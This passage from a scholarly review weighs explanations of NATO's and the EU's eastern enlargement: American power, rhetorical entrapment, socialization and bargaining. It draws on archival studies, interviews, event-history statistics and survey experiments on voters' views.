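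The public case therefore left out a motive. But the staff also put the democratic reason first in an internal paper, so they did not invent it for outsiders. Shifrinson (2020), in *NATO enlargement and US foreign policy*, describes a similar shift from Bush to Clinton. Bush's officials stressed the American role in Europe, while Clinton's presented enlargement as support for democracy and kept the hedge against Russia. According to the Wilson Center's *New Sources on NATO Enlargement from the Clinton Presidential Library*, files from the library suggest that enlargement was not purely about Russia and that officials also wanted to give NATO a new political purpose.

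Schimmelfennig objected to the hedging explanation before most of these papers became public. He argued that if Washington feared Russia would recover, it should have admitted the countries Russia was most likely to threaten, above all the Baltic states and Ukraine, or admitted everyone at once while Russia was weak. Instead, it started with three countries that could probably have joined later. This is a strong objection to the idea that Washington planned to contain Russia, but a weaker one to the idea that it planned to keep NATO at the centre of European security, since any successful enlargement would have helped do that.

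The advocates also disagreed about how to enlarge. Some wanted to give a few countries full membership quickly, and others preferred to offer many countries a slower, phased route. In *How to Enlarge NATO*, Sarotte (2019) traces this debate through records from the Clinton library, the Defense Department and the State Department, many of them declassified at her request. She attributes the first group's victory to Russian missteps, pressure from Central and Eastern European leaders, and "above all" the Republicans' success in the November 1994 congressional elections, in which their platform called for faster enlargement.

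The October plan shows that Lake's staff were already preparing for enlargement before the elections. They expected NATO to choose new members no earlier than the first half of a second Clinton term, and it did so in July 1997, six months into that term. So the Republican victory did not start the policy or make NATO choose members earlier than the staff had planned. It may well have weakened the people who wanted a slower route and made it harder for Clinton to change his mind.

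In a thesis tracing the decision through a series of critical junctures, Smith (2026) concludes that enlargement was not premeditated, although it fitted American policy in Europe. This is compatible with Shifrinson's finding of a consensus among officials in 1992, because officials can want something for years without having a plan that survives a change of president. In the autumn of 1993, the Partnership could still have become a lasting substitute for enlargement.

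### Why the allies went along

Each of NATO's steps followed an American one. It adopted the Partnership for Peace after the American agencies had agreed on it, and began a study of enlargement in December 1994, as Lake's staff had proposed. The study, published in September 1995, built on principles Perry had drawn up. Germany's ambassador to NATO complained that the Americans were negotiating with the candidates and presenting the alliance with decisions already made.

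Schimmelfennig sorts the members by how they viewed early enlargement in 1993 and whom they wanted to invite in 1997:

| | First group of three | Romania and Slovenia too |
|---|---|---|
| For early enlargement | United States, Germany, Denmark, Netherlands, Norway | Belgium, Luxembourg |
| Reluctant | Britain, Iceland | France, Italy, Canada, Greece, Portugal, Spain, Turkey |

Most supporters of enlargement were in the north-east of the alliance, close to Poland. France thought enlargement would preserve American dominance and strengthen Germany. Italy cared more about the Mediterranean, and Britain feared for NATO's military effectiveness and its relations with Russia.

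These nine reluctant members had good reasons to follow the United States anyway. They still relied on it for protection in case Russia became dangerous again, and their failure to stop the war in Yugoslavia had shown how much they needed American forces. Many also preferred American leadership to French or German leadership.

Power explains these allies' consent better than their silence. None of them publicly opposed enlargement in principle. They could also have demanded concessions, because Clinton had committed himself to American voters and needed every ally's agreement, but Schimmelfennig found no sign of hard bargaining. French officials are said to have attacked the plan fiercely in private, but they kept quiet in public because they feared accusations of a new Yalta. Paul Gallis, who followed the allies' views for the US Congress, told Schimmelfennig that moral pressure from Poland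 and other candidates did more to silence France than American pressure did. In Britain, people remembered the Polish soldiers who had fought alongside the British in the Second World War.

This is the strongest evidence of entrapment in the NATO case, though it rests on a few interviews, mostly with Americans and Germans, and not on French or British files. The reluctant members may also have had little to bargain over. By NATO's lowest estimate, enlargement would cost the existing members less than $2 billion in total, because the newcomers would pay for most of their own modernisation. Washington also addressed the biggest worry, Russia's reaction. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson recount that it put off concrete steps until after the Russian election of 1996, agreed not to station permanent forces in the new members for the time being, and backed a formal agreement between NATO and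 Russia in 1997. By then, a British official who had feared a quarrel with Moscow had less reason to object. Turkey did try to bargain later, threatening for a while to block ratification unless the EU recognised it as a candidate.

### Romania and Slovenia

The dispute in Madrid separates the two explanations better than the earlier steps do, because for once the inclusive argument and American power pulled in opposite directions. Schimmelfennig compares the candidates on Freedom House ratings for 1996 and 1997. Except for the number of years, lower figures are better:

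| Country | Political rights | Civil liberties | Years rated free | Democracy | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.38 | 1.88 |
| Hungary | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Poland | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Slovenia | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| Romania | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.88 | 4.63 |

Romania was a weak candidate by NATO's published standard, but Slovenia was a good one. Slovenia was also the richest candidate, and its territory would have linked Italy to Hungary, which bordered no NATO member. Nine allies wanted to admit Slovenia, and Britain would have welcomed it too. The United States refused without fully consulting the other allies on the choice of three candidates. Fear of Senate opposition does not explain the refusal well, because several senators wanted to admit Slovenia, Romania or both.

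If arguments from shared values could bind a member regardless of its power, Slovenia should have been admitted. Schimmelfennig argues that NATO's values committed it to enlargement but did not determine how many countries to admit, so the United States could refuse Slovenia without contradicting itself. He uses this to explain why the allies argued openly about the number of newcomers and about nothing else, but he relies on American power to explain who won.

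The inclusive side was not very convincing either. Seven of its nine members had been reluctant to enlarge at all. France regarded Romania as its client and a counterweight to Germany's friends in Central Europe. Italian analysts described their government's support for south-eastern candidates as "damage-control", a way to balance an eastward move it could no longer stop. These governments were using the community's values to advance their own interests, as the candidates had, but against an opponent that did not need their approval.

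American officials were no more consistent. In October 1994 Lake's staff wanted to keep membership possible for Romania and Bulgaria, and to counter what they saw as the allies' preference for the Central Europeans. Keeping membership possible was less than inviting the two countries, so the Americans did not completely reverse their position, but within three years they and the allies had largely exchanged arguments.

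NATO's result was closer to the EU's than the quarrel suggests. The losing side in Madrid got a promise of further enlargement, and its counterpart in Luxembourg got a process that included all ten candidates. In both organizations, appeals to a united Europe helped secure a commitment to the countries left out of the first group but did not get them into it.

### Who was entrapped

Entrapment requires someone who would rather have refused, and Clinton hardly fits that description. Havel and Wałęsa seem to have encouraged a president who already shared their beliefs and soon found the policy useful, which counts as persuasion or a lucky match of interests. The reluctant allies fit the theory better, but the same appeals had not persuaded them in 1991, when the United States was also holding back. They gave way only after the United States had changed its position.

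Some officials clearly thought that words could bind them, because they were careful about what they put in writing. Lake's staff recommended avoiding an explicit checklist for candidates. The 1995 Study on NATO Enlargement stated that there was "no fixed or rigid list of criteria" and that the allies would decide case by case. A NATO official who worked on the study told Schimmelfennig that this was its most important paragraph, because the allies did not want to create momentum they could not stop. In Schimmelfennig's theory, a clear standard makes entrapment easier, and these officials acted as if they agreed.

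The candidates tried to make the vague promise binding. One of their diplomats described "pestering" NATO at every meeting, with the message that "we will make your life impossible if you don't admit us". A Polish ambassador in Washington spoke of embarrassing "the living daylights out of the United States". The candidates also made the domestic changes NATO asked for, which left the alliance fewer respectable reasons to refuse them.

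Both governments and candidates changed their arguments to suit their audience. Polish officials had first spoken of the threat from Russia, but when the US Senate had to ratify the accessions, their ambassador argued that enlargement would improve Polish-Russian relations. The Clinton administration set up an office to win the vote. It decided that the conservative senator Jesse Helms mattered most, and it began to emphasize military strength instead of democracy when speaking to senators. Bruce Jackson, a Lockheed Martin director who ran a private campaign for ratification, nevertheless recalled that "what was selling was the values".

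The advocates of enlargement may have constrained themselves more than anyone else, because they had justified admitting three countries by a principle that applied to many more. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright promised in May 1997 that no European democracy would be excluded "because of where it sits on the map". The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined in March 1999. At its fiftieth-anniversary summit the next month, NATO pledged to "continue to welcome new members", and Romania and Slovenia were among the seven that joined in 2004.

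## Fieldwork on socialization

Explanations of enlargement that rely on socialization often conflate two claims. One is that the candidates took on Western norms and so came to count as "one of us". The other is that officials in existing member states had absorbed their community's norms so fully that they felt bound to admit any state that met them. Either could be true without the other. For example, a candidate might change its laws only to get in, yet look enough like a proper member that a member state's minister feels a duty to admit it.

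### NATO as a teacher

In *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization?*, a study of NATO's dealings with the Czech Republic and Romania, Gheciu (2005) argues that candidates' beliefs changed. Her book *NATO in the "New Europe"* has a chapter on *NATO's Socialization Practices in the Post–Cold War Period*, then one on each country, and lists interviews from 1999 and 2000.

In Gheciu's account, NATO used teaching and persuasion to spread liberal-democratic norms of security. Teaching gave people in the two countries a framework for interpreting the world and judging what was proper. Because NATO shared this framework, its appeals to it became more persuasive. For example, a hypothetical officer who has learned that elected civilians should control the army is easier to persuade that parliament should see the defence budget. Gheciu calls this a form of power, although it requires neither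 threats nor money.

For the teaching to work, both sides had to accept their roles as teacher and student, the students had to identify with the Western community that NATO claimed to embody, and the two sides had to meet regularly. Gheciu finds that where these conditions held, NATO often changed how its students behaved and also how they defined their country's identity and interests, which would count as deep socialization.

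The dates of the interviews matter because the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and Czechs interviewed after that no longer had to impress anyone to get in. Romanians, whom NATO had passed over in 1997, still had every reason to sound as if they had learned what NATO taught. NATO had invited the Czech Republic in July 1997, so nothing Czechs learned after that can explain the invitation.

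One of the conditions also limits what the study can show about admission. If teaching worked only on people who already identified with the West, their sense of belonging came before the lessons. Teaching might have deepened that sense, or helped people learn what belonging required of them, but it can hardly have created it.

### Persuasion with and without a reward

The people NATO taught also wanted something from it, so it is hard to distinguish learning from calculation. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, separated the two by comparing cases in which European organisations used only persuasion with cases in which they also made membership conditional on the outcome.

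Kelley studied laws on ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia from 1991 to 1999. She interviewed 76 people, including politicians from different ethnic groups and officials of the international organisations involved, and divided the record into 64 cases by issue and government. Three organisations tried to influence these laws: the EU, the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. All four states already belonged to the OSCE or joined it at independence, so it could not offer membership and could only persuade, praise and shame.

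Of the 20 cases in which no organisation took part, 4 ended with a law that at least partly met European standards, compared with 23 of the 44 cases in which at least one took part. The improvement came almost entirely from conditionality. Persuasion and social pressure alone produced a fully compatible law in only 2 of 25 cases, while adding a membership condition did so in almost three-quarters of 19 cases. Kelley estimates that when domestic opposition was strong, the chance of full compatibility was 3 percent with persuasion alone and 57 percent with a membership condition added.

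In Latvia, membership conditions achieved more than persuasion. Independence left about 700,000 residents without citizenship, and in 1994 parliament passed a law that would have naturalised roughly 2,000 of them a year, so the last would have waited 350 years. The OSCE's advice had achieved little, but the Council of Europe told Latvia it could not join with such a law. Prime Minister Valdis Birkavs asked the president to send it back, saying "We shall not allow this law to bar our way to Europe." Parliament dropped the quota within weeks. Once Latvia had secured its place in the Council, the law's remaining problems persisted through several more years of persuasion, until the EU attached its own membership condition in the late 1990s.

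Romania is the reverse case. When the Council of Europe invited Romania to join in 1993, it asked for a law on national minorities. Romania joined first, promised repeatedly to pass the law, and never did.

Kelley's cases met many of the conditions Gheciu thinks teaching needs. The states were in transition and wanted to join the organisations' community, and their politicians often met the organisations' envoys. But some politicians were polite to Max van der Stoel, the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, and mocked his suggestions after he left.

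Still, the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kelley measures laws rather than beliefs, and a few converts in a ministry cannot get a law through a hostile parliament. Citizenship and language also touched people's idea of the nation, and persuasion alone worked mainly where opposition was low. NATO's lessons may have met less resistance. Persuasion also helped shape the reforms that conditionality set in motion. For instance, the European organisations helped devise the "windows" system that replaced Latvia's quota. Whenever the organisations applied a condition, they also argued for the change, so Kelley has no cases of conditionality alone. She judges from the individual histories that the incentive would probably have been enough in the end.

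### The external incentives model

A larger project reached a similar result. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, drew on comparative case studies from many policy areas and candidate countries, and found that an "external incentives model" best explained why candidates adopted EU rules. In this model a government compares the reward on offer with what compliance will cost it at home. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, list what affects the choice:

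- The reward counts for more if it is large and close. Membership is worth more than association, and next year is better than some day.
- The conditions have to be clear, so that the government knows what to do.
- The government must believe both that the EU will refuse it if it fails and that the EU will admit it if it succeeds.
- The domestic cost must be bearable. It rises if reform could lose the government its majority, or if it harms groups that can block the change.

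The main alternatives to the model were social learning, in which governments adopt a rule because they find it legitimate, and lesson-drawing, in which they copy it because it solves a problem at home. Before the EU offered membership, candidates had adopted its rules only selectively. Afterwards, conditionality became the main reason they adopted EU rules, and the other two mechanisms mattered mostly where no membership condition applied.

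The third item on the list contains a difficulty, because a club that hardly needs the candidate can easily threaten to keep it out but can also easily break a promise to let it in. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier take the EU's offer as given in this model, but in their separate work they trace it to the incumbents' norms and sense of responsibility. The two kinds of explanation fit together quite well. If incumbents could not go back on their public commitments without embarrassment, their promise was more believable, and even a purely self-interested candidate had more reason to reform.

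Candidates could therefore entrap incumbents without believing in the norms they invoked. Incumbents could observe a candidate's laws and elections but not its politicians' convictions, and the Copenhagen criteria covered only what they could observe.

### Officials in Brussels

Most of the evidence on the incumbents' side comes from offices where people from different countries work together every week. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, a 2005 collection with an introduction by Jeffrey Checkel, examined whether such work changes the people who do it. It distinguished three mechanisms: strategic calculation, in which people follow a norm for the rewards; role playing, which produces thin socialization; and normative suasion, in which argument convinces people that the norm is right.

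The European Commission ought to be the easiest place to find deep socialization, because its staff must serve the European interest and may not take instructions from any government. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe 2005) draws on questionnaires answered by 105 of the Commission's most senior officials in 1996 and 93 in 2002. The officials were clearly more pro-European than national elites or the public. Across thirteen policies, their support for deciding matters at the European level averaged 65 percent, compared with 56 percent among national elites and 53 percent among the public.

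Working at the Commission explained little of officials' support for supranational government. On a seven-point scale of support, each year of service added 0.014 points, so an official would need about 71 years to move up one point. Their backgrounds in their home countries mattered much more. Officials from federal states, who were used to several levels of government, were more supportive, while those who had served for a long time in a national ministry tended to be less supportive.

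The exception was the 78 people who had joined before the age of thirty, for whom each year added 0.077 points, or one point in about thirteen years. Hooghe borrows Gheciu's phrase "baby generals" for recruits with so little relevant experience that they are almost blank slates. If the same holds for candidates, NATO was more likely to socialize young officers than ministers.

National officials who attend EU meetings in the Council showed even less change. Beyers (2002), in *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, found that those with more exposure to Brussels did not see their role in more supranational terms, and that their experience at home again mattered more.

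In *The Janus Face of Brussels*, Lewis (2005) found stronger effects among the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies, who meet weekly to prepare the ministers' decisions. They had unwritten rules against pushing for a vote, and they were expected to drop an argument that failed to convince the others. Each felt responsible for both reaching an agreement and defending a national position. The German ambassador Dietrich von Kyaw joked that people at home called him the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor) instead of the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative). Lewis concludes that the ambassadors had internalized the group's norms without giving up their national loyalty.

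Later researchers often cited the collection as proof that international organisations do not socialize their staff, although its contributors disagreed. In *Do International Institutions Matter?*, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018) point out that most earlier work compared people who had served for different lengths of time, and who may already have differed when they arrived. They instead compared the answers that the same Commission staff gave in 2008 and 2014, and used reorganisations that affected only some of the staff to help identify what caused any change. They found that the institution does shape its officials' values, and that the strength of the effect depends on gender and age at entry.

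That result weakens the case against socialization, but it gives little support to the claim that officials felt bound to enlarge. Attachment to the EU's institutions could even lead officials to oppose admitting new members, since reluctant governments argued that a larger Community would be harder to integrate further. The ambassadors' duty to find agreement did not commit them to enlargement, because they could also agree on association. Lewis also thinks that their habits depend on insulation from domestic politics, whereas national leaders made the main commitments on enlargement at summits, in view of their voters.

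If some leaders did feel a duty to the east, they may have learned it outside NATO and the EU. Volker Rühe's sense of duty came partly from knowing Polish dissidents before 1989, long before he attended a meeting of NATO defence ministers. This would fit Hooghe's finding that people mostly bring their international norms from home.

### What an interview can show

Researchers cannot infer beliefs from votes, so they have to ask people what they believe. Hooghe spent 180 hours interviewing 137 senior Commission officials, but warns that people may lie about their preferences or be unable to express them. Anonymity helps reduce lying, but it does less for people who dislike the questions, such as the official who filled a questionnaire with critical comments and refused to take a position on any item.

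Interviews are good evidence of how a decision unfolded, which arguments people heard and what they considered respectable to say, but weaker evidence of why they acted, especially when the answer flatters them. Liia Hanni, an Estonian member of parliament, acknowledged to Kelley that she changed her vote on citizenship for stateless children because of the link to EU membership. Her account is more convincing than a claim of principle would have been, because it is less flattering. A Romanian official who told a Western academic in 1999 that NATO's values were Romania's values may have been sincere, but would have said the same thing even if they were not.

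Memory is another problem. Someone who has come to believe in a norm may forget ever having doubted it, so Murdoch and colleagues compared answers given six years apart instead of asking people how they had changed.

Researchers can also look for behaviour that calculation would not explain. Lewis looked for ambassadors who dropped a demand when they could have used a veto. This leaves some doubt, because an ambassador who gives way may expect a favour later. Hooghe proposes checking whether people's views change when the incentives do, which would show that they were calculating. If they keep their views, they had probably come to believe in them.

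### After the reward

Accession greatly changed states' incentives to comply, because the EU could no longer withhold membership and could punish breaches only with much milder sanctions. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier therefore expected compliance to decline.

The new members' compliance with single market rules mostly did not decline after accession. From 2008 to 2015, most of them had fewer formal infringement warnings than most of the old members, with Poland the main exception. This contradicts the external incentives model and is consistent with socialization, but the threat of fines may also have kept governments compliant, since the Commission can take them to court over these rules. Administrative routine may explain the record as well as belief does, because states that had built better offices for applying EU law before accession also did better afterwards.

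Democracy is the harder test of socialization. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe how governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 concentrated power and undermined fair political competition. Both countries had been among the best candidates, in the first group that both NATO and the EU chose. The qualities that existing members had recognised as "one of us" did not hold these governments to liberal norms once membership was safe.

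The model does explain why the EU's response was weak. Under Article 7 of its treaty, the EU can suspend a member's rights only if all the other members first agree that there has been a serious breach, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other. The Commission had more success where ordinary EU law applied. Hungary gave way over the forced early retirement of judges, although it compensated them instead of reinstating them.

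The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018. In 2022 the member states froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds. Polish voters removed their government in 2023, and the Commission closed the Polish case the next year after the new government promised to restore the independence of the courts.

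Backsliding counts strongly against the idea that accession turned whole states into convinced liberals. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the Polish politicians who weakened the courts were mostly not the ones who had negotiated entry, and many Poles opposed them throughout. It also does not directly test Gheciu's account, which concerns security norms in two other countries. The external incentives model cannot easily explain why the worst cases were Hungary and Poland either, because sanctions were weak for every new member.

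Critics also object that research on socialization treats easterners as passive pupils and overlooks how they changed the West. The history of admission supports this objection. In 1991, Havel told the allies what their own values required. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe influence as running both ways between the EU and its members, but only from the EU to the candidates while they were seeking admission. Accession gave the newcomers votes and vetoes, which Hungary later used against Ukraine.

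The EU has become more demanding of candidates. It now opens the accession chapters on courts, rights and justice first and closes them last, so that it can watch a candidate's conduct for longer. The Commission has also called for stronger safeguards after accession, which suggests that it does not expect a candidate's good behaviour to last on its own.

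## Statistical studies and survey experiments

Researchers can also study which countries members admitted, how soon and on what terms, rather than what officials say. If members admit countries that share their values, democracy should predict admission, but if they follow their interests, what they gain or lose from each enlargement should predict it better.

### The ten candidates of 1997

Schimmelfennig compares the ten candidates' economies as well as their politics. In the Freedom House columns below, lower figures are better. The last column comes from Polity III, a separate dataset that gives the most democratic countries a 10.

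| Country | Chosen in 1997 | Political rights | Civil liberties | Democracy | Economy | Polity III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.88 | 10 |
| Estonia | Yes | 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 8 |
| Hungary | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 10 |
| Poland | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 9 |
| Slovenia | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 10 |
| Bulgaria | No | 2 | 3 | 3.81 | 5.38 | 8 |
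| Latvia | No | 2 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 8 |
| Lithuania | No | 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 10 |
| Romania | No | 2 | 3 | 3.88 | 4.63 | 8 |
| Slovakia | No | 2 | 4 | 3.81 | 3.38 | 7 |

Six of the ten countries scored 1 for political rights and 2 for civil liberties, and the EU chose five of those six. A random draw of five countries from the ten would pick only from those six about once in 42 tries, so the EU's choice is unlikely to be luck.

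Lithuania, the sixth, does not fit the sociological account, but the economic ratings fit the EU's choice perfectly. Each of the five chosen countries had a better economic rating than any of the other five, which had a 1 in 252 probability of happening by chance. Lithuania matched Estonia on all three Freedom House measures of politics and did better on Polity III, but its economic rating was worse.

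A defender of the norm-based account can reply that the Copenhagen criteria also cover the economy, so economic weakness was a legitimate reason for delay. The delay was also short. The EU decided in December 1999 to open talks with the remaining five and opened them in February 2000, and Lithuania joined in 2004 with the countries that had started talks earlier.

### Three organisations over half a century

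Because one decision about ten countries is a small sample, *Liberal Community and Enlargement* (Schimmelfennig 2002) adds the Council of Europe to the EU and NATO and studies four kinds of event: a country's first institutional ties with an organisation, its application, its accession, and its suspension or exclusion. The book version, *The event history of enlargement* (Schimmelfennig 2003), covers up to 53 countries from the founding of each organisation onwards.

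The method, event history analysis, estimates how a country's characteristics affect the chance that an event will happen at a given time, if it has not happened yet. The analysis can therefore include countries that never joined. Schimmelfennig found that compliance with democratic standards was the only variable that stayed significant across organisations, kinds of event and periods.

This is the best statistical result for the norm-based side, but it shows only that the link is reliable and doesn't measure its strength. It also combines outsiders' decisions on whether to apply with members' decisions on whether to accept them. For the first forty years, most of Europe's undemocratic states belonged to the Soviet bloc and could not have joined regardless of what members thought of them. This is less of a concern because the finding is stable across periods.

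### One correlation, two explanations

A more basic difficulty is that democratic candidates are both more entitled to join under the norm and easier to absorb. They are less likely to quarrel with other members or hold up their decisions, and they tend to have stronger economies. In the table above, Freedom House's ratings for democracy and the economy have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

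In an example with invented numbers, there are four types of candidate, and admitting any of them would bring the members a gain of 5 before costs.

| Type | Democratic | Cost to members | If only the norm counts | If only interests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | Admit | Admit |
| B | No | 8 | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | Yes | 8 | Admit | Refuse |
| D | No | 3 | Refuse | Admit |

Both explanations predict the same decision for types A and B, so we cannot use them to tell which explanation is right. Suppose there were 18 candidates: eight of type A, eight of type B, and one each of types C and D. If the members cared only about cost, they would admit the eight As and the D. A researcher who looked only at democracy would still predict 16 of the 18 decisions correctly and might conclude that the members were following a norm.

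This problem is worse because cost is harder to measure than democracy. Freedom House publishes a democracy rating for every country, but nobody publishes what each candidate would cost each member, so researchers use rough substitutes such as trade or national income. If the substitute puts six of the 18 candidates in the wrong cost group, it correctly predicts only 12 decisions. Democracy then looks like the better explanation, even though cost decided every case in this example.

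We therefore need cases like C and D, which are rare. Lithuania in 1997 was a mild example of C, and its delay suggests that economic weakness mattered. Portugal, a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, was closer to D.

### Who applies and who is accepted

Pluemper, Schneider and Troeger (2006), in *The Politics of EU Eastern Enlargement*, model whether the transition countries of the east applied to the EU and, separately, whether the EU accepted them. Their Heckman selection model first estimates which countries apply, then accounts for this when estimating which are accepted. Without that correction, a researcher might mistake features that distinguish applicants from other countries for the EU's reasons for accepting them.

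Statistical research found that democracy and market reform together determined which countries applied to join the EU. The EU's response depended largely on how well it thought a country's reforms were going once the country was adopting EU law. Countries whose reforms were uncontested at home were more likely to join, because this showed that the main parties supported EU policies and that a change of government was less likely to undo them.

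Part of the correlation between democracy and membership arises at the application stage, before the EU decides anything. This weakens the event history result as evidence that members act from a sense of duty. However, autocrats may not apply because the norm makes refusal certain, in which case the norm affects membership by deterring applications. Uncontested reform is also ambiguous, since it could show either that a country has accepted the community's norms or that it will be a dependable partner.

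The main statistical weakness is that a model of this kind works best with a factor that affects whether a country applies but not whether the EU accepts it, and such factors are hard to find. Democracy would be a poor choice because it is part of the first Copenhagen criterion for membership.

*Managing risks, side payments, and simultaneous institutional enlargements* (Kimball 2019) compares the offers that NATO and the EU made to the same twelve states. Kimball used a bivariate probit to estimate the chance of each offer while allowing for unmeasured qualities that might help a country with both organisations, and found that such qualities did tend to help with both. Bilateral security agreements with the United States raised the chance of a NATO offer but had no effect on EU offers. Lower political risk made a NATO offer more likely, and lower investment risk made an EU offer more likely.

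Comparing the two organisations partly avoids the problem of one correlation fitting two theories. If American agreements had merely reflected how democratic a country was, they should have predicted EU offers as well as NATO offers. The result fits the archival evidence that American power drove NATO's enlargement. But Washington may have signed agreements with countries it already meant to bring in, so we can't be sure that the agreements led to the offers. Kimball calls the agreements side payments, but they went to candidates, so they are not evidence that anyone bought the consent of a reluctant ally such as France. Twelve states is also a very small sample for such a complicated model.

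### Who gets full rights

The best statistical evidence for the bargaining explanation concerns the terms of admission. Schneider analyzed the negotiations and results of all five EU enlargement rounds up to 2004, using a probit model to estimate the chance that a newcomer entered with restricted rights. Restrictions were more likely when an enlargement caused conflict among the existing members over its gains and costs.

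Using data from the same rounds, Pluemper and Schneider also found that members were more likely to demand restrictions when such conflicts arose. These conflicts also made it more likely that the two sides would agree to phase in the newcomer's rights.

This largely avoids the problem with democracy, because all the members in a given round faced the same candidates. Poland's level of democracy was the same for every member, so if one demanded restrictions on Polish rights and another did not, the difference must have come from the members themselves.

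The findings are much less informative about why members agreed to enlarge at all. Both studies use enlargement rounds that ended in admission, so they include no cases in which failed negotiations over compensation kept a candidate out. Schimmelfennig also expects entrapped members to haggle over the terms. So it is possible that shame or duty helped decide whether the eastern countries were admitted, while interests and bargaining power decided how much they got.

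There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be, because countries that join together tend to get similar terms. *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration* examines this for the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007. It uses two datasets that record, year by year, which parts of EU treaties and laws do not fully apply to each member. The study distinguishes exemptions, which free a new member from an obligation, from discrimination, which denies it a benefit.

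The EU treated the entrants in each round very much alike. If bargaining power alone had decided their treatment, poorer newcomers would have received more discrimination and fewer exemptions. Poorer countries and those with a stronger national identity had slightly more special arrangements in some policy areas. Within roughly a decade, the newcomers' special arrangements had become much like those of older members, and they had fewer than the southern members they most resembled.

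The study attributes equal treatment to the EU's legal principle that states are equal, so a norm seems to have limited how members could use their bargaining power. Equal treatment also sped up the talks, which suited the members. The main weakness is that the data count every arrangement equally, regardless of its size. Exclusion from the Schengen area, where members have abolished border checks, involves more than 150 treaty articles but counts as one arrangement, the same as a much smaller restriction.

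The terms of East Germany's entry can be studied separately from the decision to admit it. In April 1990 the European Community's leaders agreed in Dublin that East German territory would enter on reunification, and they left the terms for later. After that, no member could stop or delay the enlargement. In *Between Playing Hardball and Accommodating Generously*, Klein (2025) compared the terms with those of other enlargement rounds and read more than 400 archival files.

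Klein counted 187 departures from Community law for East Germany, an unusually high number. Of these, 186 were exemptions and one was discriminatory, but they did not last long. Klein concludes that norms and material interests mattered equally, because member states felt obliged to help a country that was overcoming Europe's division but also wanted to limit the cost.

The count of exemptions alone does not establish this. East Germany joined as part of Germany, which had the Community's largest economy and a vote on the terms. Klein notes that exemptions made up a similar share in the rounds that brought in northern countries such as Denmark and Sweden, which were much richer than the eastern candidates. This suggests that wealth and bargaining power may explain the generosity. Only eleven months also passed between the fall of the Berlin Wall and reunification, so some exemptions were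 unavoidable. Klein thinks Germany's bargaining position was weaker than it looks, because without a deal all Community law would have applied at once and Germany would have been in breach of it.

### What makes voters accept a newcomer

Researchers cannot randomly assign democracy to countries, but they can randomly assign the texts that survey respondents read. Differences between the groups' answers are then due to the texts or to chance. Such experiments avoid the difficulty of separating the effects of democracy and cost, but they test the public rather than governments.

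In a European Commission (2025) survey of more than 26,300 people across all 27 member states, conducted in February and March 2025, 56 percent favoured further enlargement. Support for admitting Ukraine fell from about 65 percent in 2022 to just over 50 percent in 2025, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025). The Loop's *Why the EU must act before public support for enlargement fades* reports that people who see Russia as a threat are more likely to support enlargement, even after accounting for their ideology, trust in the EU, and social and economic position. This fits a security explanation, but people who fear Russia may also feel more solidarity with its neighbours.

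*Making the Club Stronger* (Ferry, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people react when a country joins one of the EU's inner circles. In the first, in December 2023, 1,104 Italians read a text about Croatia adopting the euro, Croatia joining Schengen, or diet, then rated their agreement with five statements, such as that the EU is necessary. The researchers treat the combined score as a measure of the EU's legitimacy. Reading about Croatia's entry raised this score by 16 to 18 percent of a standard deviation, a small effect, and raised respondents' estimate of how much people respect Croatia by about 4 points on a scale of 100.

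The second experiment, with 1,374 Italians in March 2025, tested whether knowing that the newcomer had to meet conditions increases the EU's legitimacy and respect for the newcomer. Some respondents read about Croatia and others about Bulgaria, with or without a passage saying that countries must pass evaluations on border controls, visas, police cooperation and data protection. This time, none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on the EU's legitimacy. Respect for Croatia rose by 3 points after people read that it had joined. Respect for Bulgaria rose significantly, by 4 points, only when people also read about the conditions.

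The Bulgarian result suggests that a published standard can make a less popular newcomer more acceptable. As with the democracy ratings, though, there are two possible reasons: readers may have thought Bulgaria had earned its place, or they may have worried less about crime and migration.

Ferry and colleagues also surveyed 1,119 people in Switzerland and 3,418 in Germany in August 2025, adding information about an external threat. They conclude that both conditions and a shared threat can improve views of enlargement. But the evidence on conditions from Italy is fairly weak. Croatia and Bulgaria were also already EU members, and respondents were reacting to something that had already happened, so someone who respects Croatia a little more after it joins Schengen might still oppose admitting a new country to the EU.

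### Whether voters punish inconsistency

Rhetorical entrapment assumes that a government is worse off if it contradicts itself. The most closely related experiments study audience costs, political scientists' term for the support a leader loses at home by failing to follow through on a public commitment. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. All read about a country invading its neighbour, but the researchers varied what the US president promised and then did. In some versions, the president justified a change of course by citing new information and the agreement of military experts.

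| President's promise | President's action | Approval | Approval when citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out | Stayed out | 51% | |
| To send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| To send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% | |
| To stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

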